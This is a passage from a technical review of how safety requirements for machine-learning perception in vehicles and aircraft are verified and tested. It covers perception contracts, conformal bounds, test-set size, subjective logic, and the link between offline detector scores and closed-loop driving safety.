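The gust of wind illustrates the main objection to all these methods, which is that engineers prove a property of a mathematical model, and the real system may behave differently. The camera-landing proof, for example, assumes an approach speed of 10 metres per second, much slower than a typical light aircraft's.

| Method | Proved | Assumed about the rest of the system | Left to measurement |
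|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged boxes (Schuster and colleagues) | The enlarged box covers the labelled one | The planner keeps out of the whole box | Whether every object has a box with the minimum IoU |
| Perception contracts (Astorga and colleagues) | The system is safe if every estimate is within the contract | The model includes everything the real vehicle can do | Share of estimates within the contract |
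| Confusion matrix (Badithela and colleagues) | The chain gives the probability of meeting the requirement | The controller believes every reading, and the surroundings don't change | Error rates, and whether errors are independent |
| Weakest assumption (Păsăreanu and colleagues) | The aircraft is safe if and only if the estimates meet the assumption | A few position and heading bands describe the aircraft's motion | How often the network violates the assumption |

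One way to make the proof apply to the real system is to make the model broad enough to include that system's behaviour. Astorga and colleagues prove some of their contracts for any speed between 2.5 and 3 metres per second instead of a single speed. Someone still has to check that the real vehicle stays within the model, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima did when they compared their stopped-car model with real driving software.

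Astorga and colleagues also argue that a contract makes testing more informative. A tester who only watches whether the car stays in its lane will pass an estimate that is harmless at low speed, even if it violates the contract because it would be dangerous at some higher speed the model allows. To check the contract, testers must know the vehicle's true position, which usually requires a simulator or a test site with extra sensors.

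Astorga and colleagues concede that nobody can prove a network always stays within its contract, because no formal description specifies which images belong to which true state. Several papers from 2025 therefore attach a probability to the premise that it does. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which turns a sample of past errors into a bound on the next one. If a team sorts 999 measured errors from smallest to largest, the next error has at least a 99% probability of being no larger than the 990th, provided that it arises under the same conditions.

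A single bound for all states would have to cover the network's largest errors, so the paper calculates separate bounds for different regions. Switching between bounds multiplies the number of possible paths, so *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Turnquist, 2025) extends this approach with an algorithm that merges similar branches of the calculation. Merging makes the result less precise but keeps the calculation manageable.

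*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses the objection most directly. It verifies a model whose probabilities are ranges instead of single values, then validates that model in the new environment where the system will operate. The resulting guarantee combines a probability that the system is safe with a level of confidence that the model fits that environment.

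In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) try to avoid sampling altogether. They describe mathematically how the camera image changes as the system moves, which lets them bound all the images the system could receive and then all the states it could reach. They demonstrate this on benchmark control tasks. On a public road, the description would also have to cover rain, glare and differences in people's clothing.

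Engineers can also use a contract while the system is running. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use one to find which true states could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts as if the riskiest of them were true. In simulated cruise control, this prevented the safety violation in 33 of 45 scenarios that had been unsafe and made trips only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers suggest that in the other 12, the true state may have been outside the set their method had learned from data.

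## From operating conditions to a test set

A perception contract is useful only if engineers can measure how often the model's estimates stay within it, and they must also measure any miss rate derived from a fault tree. These requirements apply to the system in operation, but developers test the model on stored images. The test results support the requirements only if there are enough images and they resemble what the system will encounter.

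### "Under all conditions"

Safety requirements often end with a phrase such as "under all ODD conditions". An average over a test set doesn't show that a requirement holds in each condition. Suppose Pai's runway network, which is allowed to miss the sign in up to 10% of images, misses it in 8% of images in clear weather and 30% in rain. If 5% of signs appear in rain, the average miss rate is 9.1%, which meets the limit. But in rain the system would fail to confirm about one sign in 26, even if misses within each approach were independent. Over all weather it would fail to confirm about one in 515, almost ten times the target rate.

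The York guidance calls for separate performance and robustness requirements. In their lane-keeping study, Shahbeigi and colleagues combine the two by assigning each performance requirement to one or more partial operational domains (PODs), which are subsets of the ODD. They start with one POD, such as a highway in sunshine, change an attribute such as the weather to create another, and repeat until the PODs together cover everything in the ODD that could affect the model. Their published limits on accuracy, recall and precision apply only to the first POD.

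Engineers may leave out attributes that don't affect the model, as long as they record the decision, but it can be hard to tell which attributes those are. The study gives ambient temperature as an example of one that may not matter. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025), a second York paper from the same year, lists extreme temperature among the things that degrade camera images.

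That second paper proposes a systematic way to list degraded conditions. It starts from thirty known causes of camera degradation and excludes those that only slow the camera down or make it drop frames, because they don't change what an image shows. Dropped frames still have to be dealt with separately, since they can also make a tracker lose an object. Each remaining cause gets two or three states, such as "normal", "low" and "high", and a grid lists the combinations of states within each group.

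| Group | Example | Situations in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing variation | Misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Usage | Scratched lens | 108 |
| Environment | Low light | 12 |
| Interaction with the rest of the car | Distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

Each row of the grid then completes a requirement. For example, row 1 gives the requirement that the detector shall identify pedestrians at the crossing when nothing is degraded.

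The five grids contain a manageable 252 situations, but none of these situations pairs a scratched lens with low light, because the two belong to different groups. Combining the groups fully would give about 80 million situations. As a compromise, a team could test every pair of states, of which there are at most 1,288.

The definitions of the states can also be circular. The paper describes a "high" level of scratching as one that impairs object detection, so a requirement to detect objects reliably through such a lens contradicts itself. The definition would have to use something measurable on the lens or the image. This is a position paper, and its authors haven't yet tested a model against the grid.

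### Human vision as a benchmark

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measure the image instead. Their principle is that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the model's either.

They first needed a scale for the size of a change. A brightness setting won't do, because brightening a dark photograph helps and brightening a pale one hides things. They use

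visual change = 1 − VIF

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 when the altered image is as good as the original. Changes that people can't see, or that improve the image, count as 0.

They then used a checklist of hazards in computer vision to choose eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, brightness and contrast. About 2,000 people recruited online saw images for 200 milliseconds each and answered whether they showed a car. Five people judged each image, which gave 80,000 answers for the main dataset, ImageNet. For each kind of change, the researchers looked for the level at which people's performance fell significantly. That level became the limit in two requirements:

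- **Correctness:** on images changed up to the limit, the model must be at least as accurate as on the originals.
- **Consistency:** on images changed up to the limit, the model must keep its original answer at least as often as it does when the change is minimal.

The consistency requirement can be checked without labels. For frost, the limits were 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for consistency. For contrast, they were 0.77 and 0.28, so people began to change their answers long before their accuracy fell.

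None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but that result sounds worse than it is. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, was 99.5% accurate on the original images and 99.1% accurate on noisy ones. Given the uncertainty in that comparison, it could have passed only by scoring a full percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the originals, which is impossible because its accuracy would have to exceed 100%. The size of the drop in accuracy is more informative. Models trained on ImageNet lost 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, while models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, lost 0.8 to 8.

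The correctness requirement also compares the model's accuracy on the changed images with its accuracy on the originals, rather than with human accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, ResNet50 passes by classifying a third of the images correctly both before and after the change. The requirement therefore needs to be paired with a separate minimum accuracy.

Human vision is a poor standard in conditions where people see badly. In thick fog, a model could meet that standard and still miss a pedestrian on the crossing. Meeting the safety requirement would then take a different sensor, a lower speed or a narrower ODD. A standard based on a 200-millisecond glance may also be too low, because drivers watch the road for longer than that. Laser scanners have no human equivalent on which to base a standard.

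The limits don't transfer well either. For frost, the correctness limit was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues say each combination of task, image source and type of change needs its own human data. Deciding whether an image contains a car is also much easier than locating a half-hidden child.

### Test data that should not look like the road

Hu and colleagues sampled the settings for each change uniformly, and acknowledge that heavy snow matters less in the tropics than elsewhere. A test score estimates the probability of failure in operation only if each kind of image is as common in the test set as in operation.

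Some test sets deliberately differ from the operating conditions. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, define a good test set as one that exposes defects, so they expect measured performance to drop when they add data to it. Performance dropped in both of their examples, a stop-sign recogniser and a model that finds railway tracks. One of their tools looks for combinations of conditions that are missing from the data. It can suggest unlikely ones, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, so they filter its suggestions by how likely they are in real life.

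This is a sensible way to find faults, but the resulting score doesn't estimate how often the component will fail. A team can use the same data for both purposes if it keeps the results for each condition separate and weights them by how often that condition occurs in operation, as Salay and colleagues did for normal and crowded scenes.

### How many images are enough

Even a representative test set gives only an estimate. To decide how large it must be, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a measured rate is far from the true one. For n independent images,

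probability that the two differ by more than ε ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

He sets ε at 0.012, which is half the gap between the miss rate of 0.1 required in testing and the 0.124 that the system can tolerate. He accepts a probability of 0.001 that the difference is larger. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) = 7.60 / 0.000288 ≈ 26,400

Pai chose 0.001 to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but the safety objective limits failures per flight hour, whereas 0.001 is the chance that the test as a whole is misleading. If the test is misleading, every aircraft that uses the network may miss too many signs.

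Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, so its bound is conservative. Pai suggests a normal approximation as an alternative, which would reduce the number of images to about 6,800 at a miss rate of 0.1.

The alternative is to test the system requirement directly on complete approaches to signs. The table compares the two methods at 95% confidence, using the one-sided Hoeffding inequality. The second row assumes that a target 100 times stricter halves both the limit on the network and the tolerance.

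| Target | Independent images | Independent approaches without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One missed sign in 5,000 | 10,400 | 15,000 |
| One missed sign in 500,000 | 41,600 | 1,500,000 |

Translating the requirement reduces the number of trials only modestly for the actual target. By the ten-metre rule, each approach supplies about two independent images, so 10,400 images would take about 5,200 approaches. The reduction is very large for the stricter target, but it comes entirely from assumptions about the confirmation rule and the independence of misses. The stricter the target, the more the result depends on these assumptions.

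Some of these assumptions take little testing to check. With a correlation of 0.1 between images, the system in the earlier example missed about one sign in 120, although its network met the per-image limit. A test of 500 complete approaches would have a 98% chance of revealing at least one missed sign. A team could therefore use single images to measure the miss rate and a few hundred complete approaches to look for serious dependence between misses.

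If the requirement must hold separately in every region of the ODD, each region needs its own sample. At 10,400 images each, the 252 camera situations would take 2.6 million independent images.

### Estimating what the system will meet

Software engineers call the distribution of inputs a system receives in use its operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use it in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* to estimate the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and estimate, for each cell, how likely the next input is to fall there and how often the model is wrong there. They then multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the products across all cells.

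Every input in a cell must have the same correct answer, so Dong and colleagues make the cells smaller than the distance between the two closest examples with different labels. They first tried the method on points in a square, using up to 250,000 cells.

| Dataset | Error on test data | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
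| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the models' robustness. But if the test points follow the operational profile, the test error also estimates the failure probability, and it shouldn't be ten times as high as their estimates. The likelier explanation may be how they label empty cells. When a cell contains no data, they treat the model's most common answer there as correct, so a model that is wrong throughout the cell counts as right. Sparse data leave more cells empty, and the gap is largest for the sparse dataset. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a strong assumption where a model performs very badly, and suggest asking people to label such regions.

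The published confidence limits are also too tight. The calculation appears to use the variance where the formula requires its square root. With the square root, the upper limit for the main example would be about 0.9%, not 0.49%.

An image has far too many pixels to divide into cells this way. Dong and colleagues instead use a neural network to compress each image into a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and check only a sample of regions. They applied this method to a simulated underwater vehicle and to a small wheeled robot that reads traffic signs. On the robot, training the model to resist small disturbances reduced its mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the reliability estimate suggested that the added resistance might not justify this loss.

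The method assumes that the available dataset follows the operational profile, but Dong and colleagues concede that it may not. Developers often balance their training data so that rare classes are well represented. Estimating the profile doesn't require labels, though, so a carmaker could use recordings from cars already on the road.

### How far to trust a score

Subjective logic offers a way to record how much evidence is behind a score. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, the usual formulas are

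belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

A detector that finds 49 of 50 pedestrians and one that finds 980 of 1,000 both have a recall of 98%. The uncertainty is 0.038 for the first and 0.002 for the second.

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) use subjective logic to evaluate quantitative safety requirements, and Herd and Burton, in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, apply it to the metrics themselves. They argue that a single score gives only a partial and indirect view of the risk. Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* works through an example based on their paper. A measured recall of 98% becomes a conservative 96% after allowing for measurement uncertainty. It falls to about 95% after also accounting for the model's calibration, which is how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the requirement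 were 95.5%, the second adjustment would turn a pass into a fail. The size of that adjustment depends on how the engineers model the link between calibration and recall, so they need to justify that choice too.

Neither a larger sample nor subjective logic corrects wrong labels. Suppose the runway network misses 10% of the labelled signs, but the labellers overlooked 3% of all signs, perhaps because they were faded or partly hidden, and the network missed those too. Its true miss rate is then 12.7%, above the limit of 12.4%. Overlooking 1.3% of signs would use up Pai's whole tolerance of 0.012.

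Engineers therefore combine the measured failure rate with other kinds of evidence. They can test for known weaknesses, such as sensitivity to blur, and document how they chose and checked the training data. They can also add monitors that reject unfamiliar inputs while the system runs. This evidence helps show whether a test result is likely to hold beyond the test set. But engineers often can't measure how much a precaution during development lowered the failure rate, so that part of the argument remains qualitative. Burton and Herd (2023) report significant debate about whether a convincing safety argument is possible at all for complex functions such as camera-based obstacle detection.

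### After deployment

A test set can stop being representative when operating conditions change. If the aircraft in the earlier example moved to a wetter region, where 25% of signs appear in rain, the network's average miss rate would rise from 9.1% to 13.5% and exceed the limit, even though the network hadn't changed. Pai asks engineers to consider how long they can expect the distribution of inputs to remain stable.

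When only the mix of conditions changes, a team can update the weights without labelling new data. Dong and colleagues suggest estimating the operational profile continuously from incoming data and watching for sudden changes. If the model gets worse within a condition, for example because the lens has become scratched or an airport has introduced a new design of sign, the old failure rates are wrong and the team needs new labelled data.

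*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a way to update both parts from field data. The model can run in shadow mode, where it processes real sensor data but doesn't control the vehicle. CUBICS divides the ODD into situations and keeps a separate subjective-logic opinion about the model's reliability in each. If the system assigns a 70% probability to rain, a new result counts as 0.7 of an observation for rain and 0.3 for dry weather.

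Suppose a detector finds 990 of 1,000 pedestrians in clear daylight and 9 of 10 on rainy nights. Its pooled recall is 98.9%. If the prior for each situation is an even chance of detection, the expected recall is still 98.9% in daylight but only 83% on rainy nights. If a tenth of pedestrians appear on rainy nights, the overall expected recall is 97.3%. The uncertainty is 0.167 for rainy nights and 0.002 for daylight, so the team can see that it needs more data from rainy nights. Herd and colleagues make this kind of comparison for YOLOv12, a current detector, to show that a pooled failure rate hides weaknesses in particular situations and gaps in the evidence.

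To count a miss in field data, the team has to know that a pedestrian was there, which takes another sensor or a person who checks the recording. CUBICS also assumes that the chance of failure is roughly constant within each situation and that the results are interchangeable. Frames from a single drive fit these assumptions poorly, because at ten frames a second, two minutes in a traffic jam could add 1,200 detections of the same car.

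## Whether model scores predict system safety in experiments

Researchers can measure the link between a model's errors and the system's safety, as well as calculate or prove it. They score several models on stored data (an offline or open-loop test), then let each one drive a simulated car and check whether the better-scoring models drive more safely. The simulated drive is a closed-loop test, because the model's outputs move the car and so change the model's later inputs. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest using simulation to validate a restated requirement, but they test a single component, whereas most of these experiments compare many models.

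Most of the studies report a correlation coefficient, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when they follow a straight line exactly. The coefficients below omit minus signs unless the direction matters.

### Early tests with steering networks

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a car from camera images in the CARLA simulator. They compared each network's steering error on recorded expert driving with the share of 25 trips it completed in an unfamiliar town. The correlation was only 0.39, but they had first dropped the half of the models with the worst offline error, which tends to weaken a correlation.

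Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip. The network that crashed made a large but brief mistake in a turn, which barely changed its average error.

Recordings of a good driver also never show the road from a bad position. When Codevilla and colleagues added images to the test set from two cameras turned 30 degrees to the left and right, the correlation rose to 0.77. A test set for a steering model therefore needs situations that arise only after the model has made a mistake.

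In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) compared pass/fail verdicts from offline and closed-loop tests. They tested two public steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, in 50 random scenarios each. A network passed offline if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and passed in closed loop if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

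| Offline | Closed loop | Autumn | Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 4 | 9 |
| Pass | Fail | 22 | 17 |
| Fail | Pass | 0 | 0 |
| Fail | Fail | 24 | 24 |

Autumn passed 26 scenarios offline and then failed 22 of them on the road, so an error limit of 2.5 degrees is not a sufficient restatement of "stay in the lane". In one scenario the error never reached 1 degree, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres. Small errors in the same direction add up. If an ordinary car's front wheels stayed 1 degree off, uncorrected, the car would drift 1.5 metres in about 22 metres of travel.

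Neither network drove well in any scenario it had failed offline, so Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that large offline errors always lead to violations. The evidence from Autumn is weak because it drove badly in 46 of 50 scenarios. If offline results were unrelated to driving, its four good drives would still all be among the offline passes about 6% of the time. For Chauffeur, the equivalent probability is about 0.1%.

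Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) reported the same pattern in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) report in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* that a later replication with improved methods found a closer relationship between offline and online testing.

### What newer scores predict

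In recent studies, offline scores designed around safety track closed-loop results much better than plain error does. But the closed-loop result is usually a "driving score", which measures more than safety.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight driving systems on two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores a planned path of four seconds against recorded traffic. Bench2Drive makes the system drive 220 short routes in CARLA. The NAVSIM score is

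NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

NC falls when the car causes a collision, and DAC falls when it leaves the drivable area. TTC is time to collision, C is comfort, and EP is progress along the route. The systems' rankings on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.90.

The distance between the planned path and the path a human drove barely predicted system safety. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven systems, but recalculating it from the numbers in their paper gives −0.14.

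A driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. On Bench2Drive, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5. A car that hits someone and finishes the route scores the same as one that stops harmlessly halfway, so predicting the driving score isn't the same as predicting collisions. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, and the collision term only 0.45. That 0.45 is compatible with no relationship, because there were only eight systems and all scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision term.

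SafeDrive had the best collision term but came fifth in driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that the protocol behind these figures reports slow driving separately. Chance may also have affected the ranking, since two runs of the same system can differ by about 5 points and several systems ranked near SafeDrive scored within that margin.

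Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 versions of a driving network on 36 longer routes in CARLA. Two error measures that had reached about 0.65 in the 2018 study reached 0.22 and 0.56 here. The best earlier measure reached 0.61, and their own, which multiplies each error by the network's uncertainty, reached 0.69. They estimate uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its answers vary.

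The team also tested some of the 82 versions with 10 to 30% of those parts switched off, which produced a wide range of driving quality. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect differences between impaired and intact networks, which are easier to detect than differences between two good ones. On a small radio-controlled car outdoors, plain error predicted the driving score better than the new measure did.

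### Detectors inside a complete car

The experiment by Schreier and colleagues comes closest to testing the perception requirements in earlier sections. They trained eight lidar detector designs, saved each halfway through training and at the end, and tested all 16 resulting detectors in the same simulated car with the same tracker and planner. The car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres with each detector. The table gives the correlation of each offline score with the driving score and with the number of collisions.

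| Offline score | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.703 | 0.653 |

NDS combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed. When the team computed average precision with each object weighted by the inverse of its distance, the score's correlation with collisions rose to 0.955. This supports the point about detectors A and B that misses close to the car matter most.

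These correlations are high, but 16 detectors is a small sample. Assuming the detectors are independent, the 95% interval for the correlation is 0.74 to 0.97 for average precision and 0.44 to 0.92 for the average change in the path. Schreier and colleagues calculated the offline scores from frames recorded during the closed-loop drives, so they didn't test whether a score on a separate dataset predicts collisions. They also counted collisions per evaluation, not per kilometre, which favours a car that gets stuck early.

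A correlation between offline scores and driving results can't show that a detector with a high score is safe enough. If all 16 cars crashed on every route, some once and some ten times, the correlation could still be 0.9. A strong correlation helps a developer choose between detectors quickly, since the offline scores take about four minutes and one detector's drives take three days. But a safety case needs a threshold score and evidence that detectors above it are safe enough.

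Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a score that penalises boxes that leave part of an object uncovered or place it too far away:

USC = share of the true box covered × distance ratio

They measure coverage in the camera's view. The distance ratio divides the true distance by the predicted one, with a maximum of 1, and averages the result over the object's nearest point and two visible corners. A box that covers 90% of a car and places it at 22 metres instead of 20 scores 0.9 × 20/22, or 0.82. (The printed formula takes the larger of 1 and the ratio, which would give full marks to boxes that are too far away. It should take the smaller.)

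When *USC* (2022) introduced an earlier version of this score, nobody had tested whether it improved the safety of a whole system. The group later compared the score with collision rates in closed-loop simulation. The average of the score and NDS had a correlation of 0.925 with collision rates, compared with 0.806 for NDS alone and 0.699 for mean average precision. This is the most direct evidence that a safety-weighted score predicts collisions better than an ordinary one, but Liao and colleagues don't say how many detectors the correlations are based on, so it is hard to judge how much of the difference is due to chance.

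Liao and colleagues also use a correlation to predict how many collisions better perception would prevent at a junction. They multiply the correlation (0.8) by the improvement in a detection score (7.5 points) and by the ratio of the spread in yearly collisions (2.34) to the spread in detection scores (5). The result is a predicted reduction of 2.81 collisions a year, from an estimated 5.48. But 2.34 is the random variation from year to year at one junction, not the variation between detectors, so the formula has no sound basis. For a junction with one collision a year, it would predict a reduction of 1.2, more than the total. They concede that the estimate rests on strong assumptions.

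### Scoring an error by what it does to the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed a different kind of score. They give a learned planner the true objects in a scene, then the detected ones, and measure how much its plan changes. The planner outputs probabilities for where the car should be at each future moment. If P holds these probabilities for the true objects and Q for the detected ones, the score is

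PKL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)), summed over positions x and future moments

As an invented example, suppose the planner has only two options, and when given the true objects it assigns a probability of 90% to stopping and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the probabilities swap, the score is 1.76. If it misses someone far away on the pavement and the probability of stopping drops only to 89%, the score is 0.0005. The two misses get different scores without anyone having to decide in advance how much distance matters.

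However, PKL doesn't account for whether an error makes the car more or less likely to stop. If a false alarm on an empty road raises the probability of stopping from 10% to 90%, PKL is again 1.76, although a needless stop is usually less dangerous than hitting someone.

Philion and colleagues showed people scenes in which their score, PKL, disagreed with standard scores, and the people sided with PKL 79% of the time. This is evidence about human judgement, not collisions. Schreier and colleagues tested two simpler measures of how far the plan changes, and both predicted collisions less well than average precision did. They used only one planner and didn't test PKL, so it is still unclear how well PKL predicts collisions.

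### Combining quality, relevance and time

The safety metric by Volk and colleagues starts from the quality of the detections:

quality = ½ × (1 − (misses + false alarms) / objects present + average overlap)

The detection score is then multiplied by a relevance factor and a time factor. The relevance factor is 1 unless the detector misses an object that could come within a minimum safe distance while the car brakes. For such a miss, it is 0.9 if the collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 if there is a risk of minor injury, 0.5 for serious injury and 0 for a probable death. The time factor is 1 if detection takes up to a tenth of a second, and falls steadily to 0 as the delay approaches the car's braking time. A similar score for tracking can be added.

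Suppose detection quality is 0.75, the detector misses something that could cause a serious injury, and detection takes 0.6 seconds in a car that needs 2 seconds to brake. The score is about 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.74, or 0.28, which Volk and colleagues label "bad".

Detectors can rank differently on a safety score than on mean average precision. On KITTI, the detector Faster R-CNN had a higher mean average precision than YOLOv3 (0.64 versus 0.51) but a lower safety score (0.46 versus 0.48). On a simulated country road, a third detector, RRC, found only 14% of the objects but still had a safety score of 0.79, or "very good", because most of the objects it missed were too far away to matter.

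Volk and colleagues compared their metric only with other metrics, not with collisions, and they chose the factors and labels themselves. This verdict may well be right, but there is no evidence that a car whose detector scores 0.5 has the "low probability of minor injuries" given in the label.

### Training on the safety rules themselves

A developer could also skip the restated requirement during training and reward the detector for what the car does. Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, do this in CARLA with four rules. At each step, the car's violation score grows with:

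- the square of its speed, if it is touching something ahead in its lane;
- the distance by which it is too close to stop comfortably;
- any braking without a reason;
- any failure to speed up when the road is clear.

A fixed controller drives the car using the detector's output. When a wrong detection leads to a violation, training adjusts the detector towards the correct answer, and worse violations lead to larger adjustments. The full reward is β × (perception reward) + (1 − β) × (rule reward), and the developer can adjust the balance through β. Training took 20 rounds of five short drives, or about 17 minutes of simulated driving.

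| Reward | Total violations, clear | Total violations, fog | Collision rule only, fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception only | 105.6 | 479.3 | 303.6 |
| Safety rules only | 76.5 | 129.4 | 47.4 |
| Both | 102.3 | 164.0 | 86.1 |

Not all of the improvement in fog came from learning which objects matter, because training on the rules also improved detection of objects the rules don't cover. The detector trained on perception alone almost stopped working in fog, with an accuracy of 25% for objects in the car's lane and 5% for the rest. Training on the rules raised these to 63% and 40%. The effect fits the theory better in clear weather, where accuracy rose from 54% to 84% in the lane and fell from 66% to 58% elsewhere.

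Fan and colleagues don't report the number of crashes or test drives, so a collision score of 303.6 could come from one fast crash or several slow ones. The total scores also add squared speeds to distances in metres. The detector was trained to suit one controller, so different errors could be dangerous with a new one. Someone also had to translate "drive safely" into four formulas, and those formulas need a separate argument to show that they are valid.

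### What a simulator can't settle

Almost all the closed-loop results above come from simulators. To check whether simulated images are a fair substitute for real ones, Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated sequences with stretches of real video and tested two networks on both. The average error on the real and simulated versions differed by at most 2.5 degrees in 97% of pairs for Autumn and 69% for Chauffeur. They conclude that simulated data are a reliable alternative. But 2.5 degrees is also the pass mark in their main experiment, so a network could pass on real images, fail on simulated ones and still count as consistent.

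Simulators also leave things out. Aich and colleagues note that CARLA doesn't yet model potholes or brick roads. In the experiment by Schreier and colleagues, the car read its lane and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator, so errors in perceiving either could not cause a crash.

Collisions that perception could have prevented are rare in simulation too. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares ways of deciding where in the image to run a detector, with 465 drives for each. Braking could not have prevented most of the collisions. The new method had 2 preventable collisions, and the alternatives had between 5 and 8. If two methods were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 2 to 8 would occur about 11% of the time. The paper's firmer results concern more frequent events, such as failing to brake when necessary, which are again proxies for collisions.

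*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that closed-loop results also depend on the controller, the simulator's physics and luck. It recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with traffic that reacts to the car. Using both is sensible because recorded traffic doesn't react to the car and simulated images aren't real.

### One network from sensors to steering

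Many newer systems are end-to-end, meaning that a single network turns sensor data into a planned path or steering command. The steering networks in the early experiments were also end-to-end. A requirement to detect 90% of signs can't be applied to such a network, because it doesn't output sign detections.

Some end-to-end systems do still output boxes for objects, and engineers can score those. The score secures safety only if the planner depends on the boxes in a known way. Liao and colleagues retrained one such system, SparseDrive, to take more care over the near side of each object. Its NDS fell from 52.4% to 51.5%, but its collision rate also fell, from 0.111% to 0.078%. A developer who went by NDS would have rejected the safer version. (These "collisions" are planned paths that overlap recorded road users, not crashes in a closed-loop test.)

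Developers instead test the planned path or the driving itself. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) measures how far planned paths are from a human driver's path over up to 6.4 seconds, and how often they hit other road users or leave the road. It then tests each model in 913 simulated scenes. The model drives each scene once, and only the driving up to the first collision or departure from the road counts.

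A model can score well on distance from the human path without seeing the road. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simple network matched the best systems on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration. They also cite Waymo research that found open-loop error predicts closed-loop failures within one family of networks, but not across different designs. A company could therefore calibrate an open-loop score for its own system, but would have to repeat the calibration after a redesign.

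Closed-loop tests avoid the restatement because they measure something close to the original requirement. But they don't let engineers replace a tiny failure rate with a moderate one. Pai could replace one missed sign in 5,000 with a miss rate of about one image in eight. Without a detector and a known confirmation rule, a team has to show the tiny rate directly, and 913 scenes without a collision would show only that the rate is below about one in 300.

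### Fleet crash statistics

Once enough cars are on the road, their crash record measures safety without a simulator, an independence assumption or a list of dangerous error sequences. A fleet needs to drive 1.5 million miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it has fewer than 2 crashes per million miles, the rate Bloomfield and colleagues give for conventional cars. A thousand cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover that distance in 15 days. Deaths occur roughly once per 100 million miles in the US, so the same fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without one, which would take about eight years, to show with the same confidence that its death rate is lower.

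By then the software would have changed many times. Miles driven with an old version are evidence of a new version's safety only if someone can show that the changes didn't make it worse, which again raises the question of what a model's scores mean. The same applies when a fleet moves to a new city or a snowier climate. A fleet's crash rate can also hide the danger to rare groups such as wheelchair users, as a detector's average score can.

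Most of these experiments are limited by their use of simulated collisions, and fleet statistics could help with this. A company that records its detector's errors along with hard braking and near misses could test on real roads whether its chosen score predicts danger. But fleet statistics can't support the decision to put the first cars on the road, and a developer can't use them to decide how many misses to allow.
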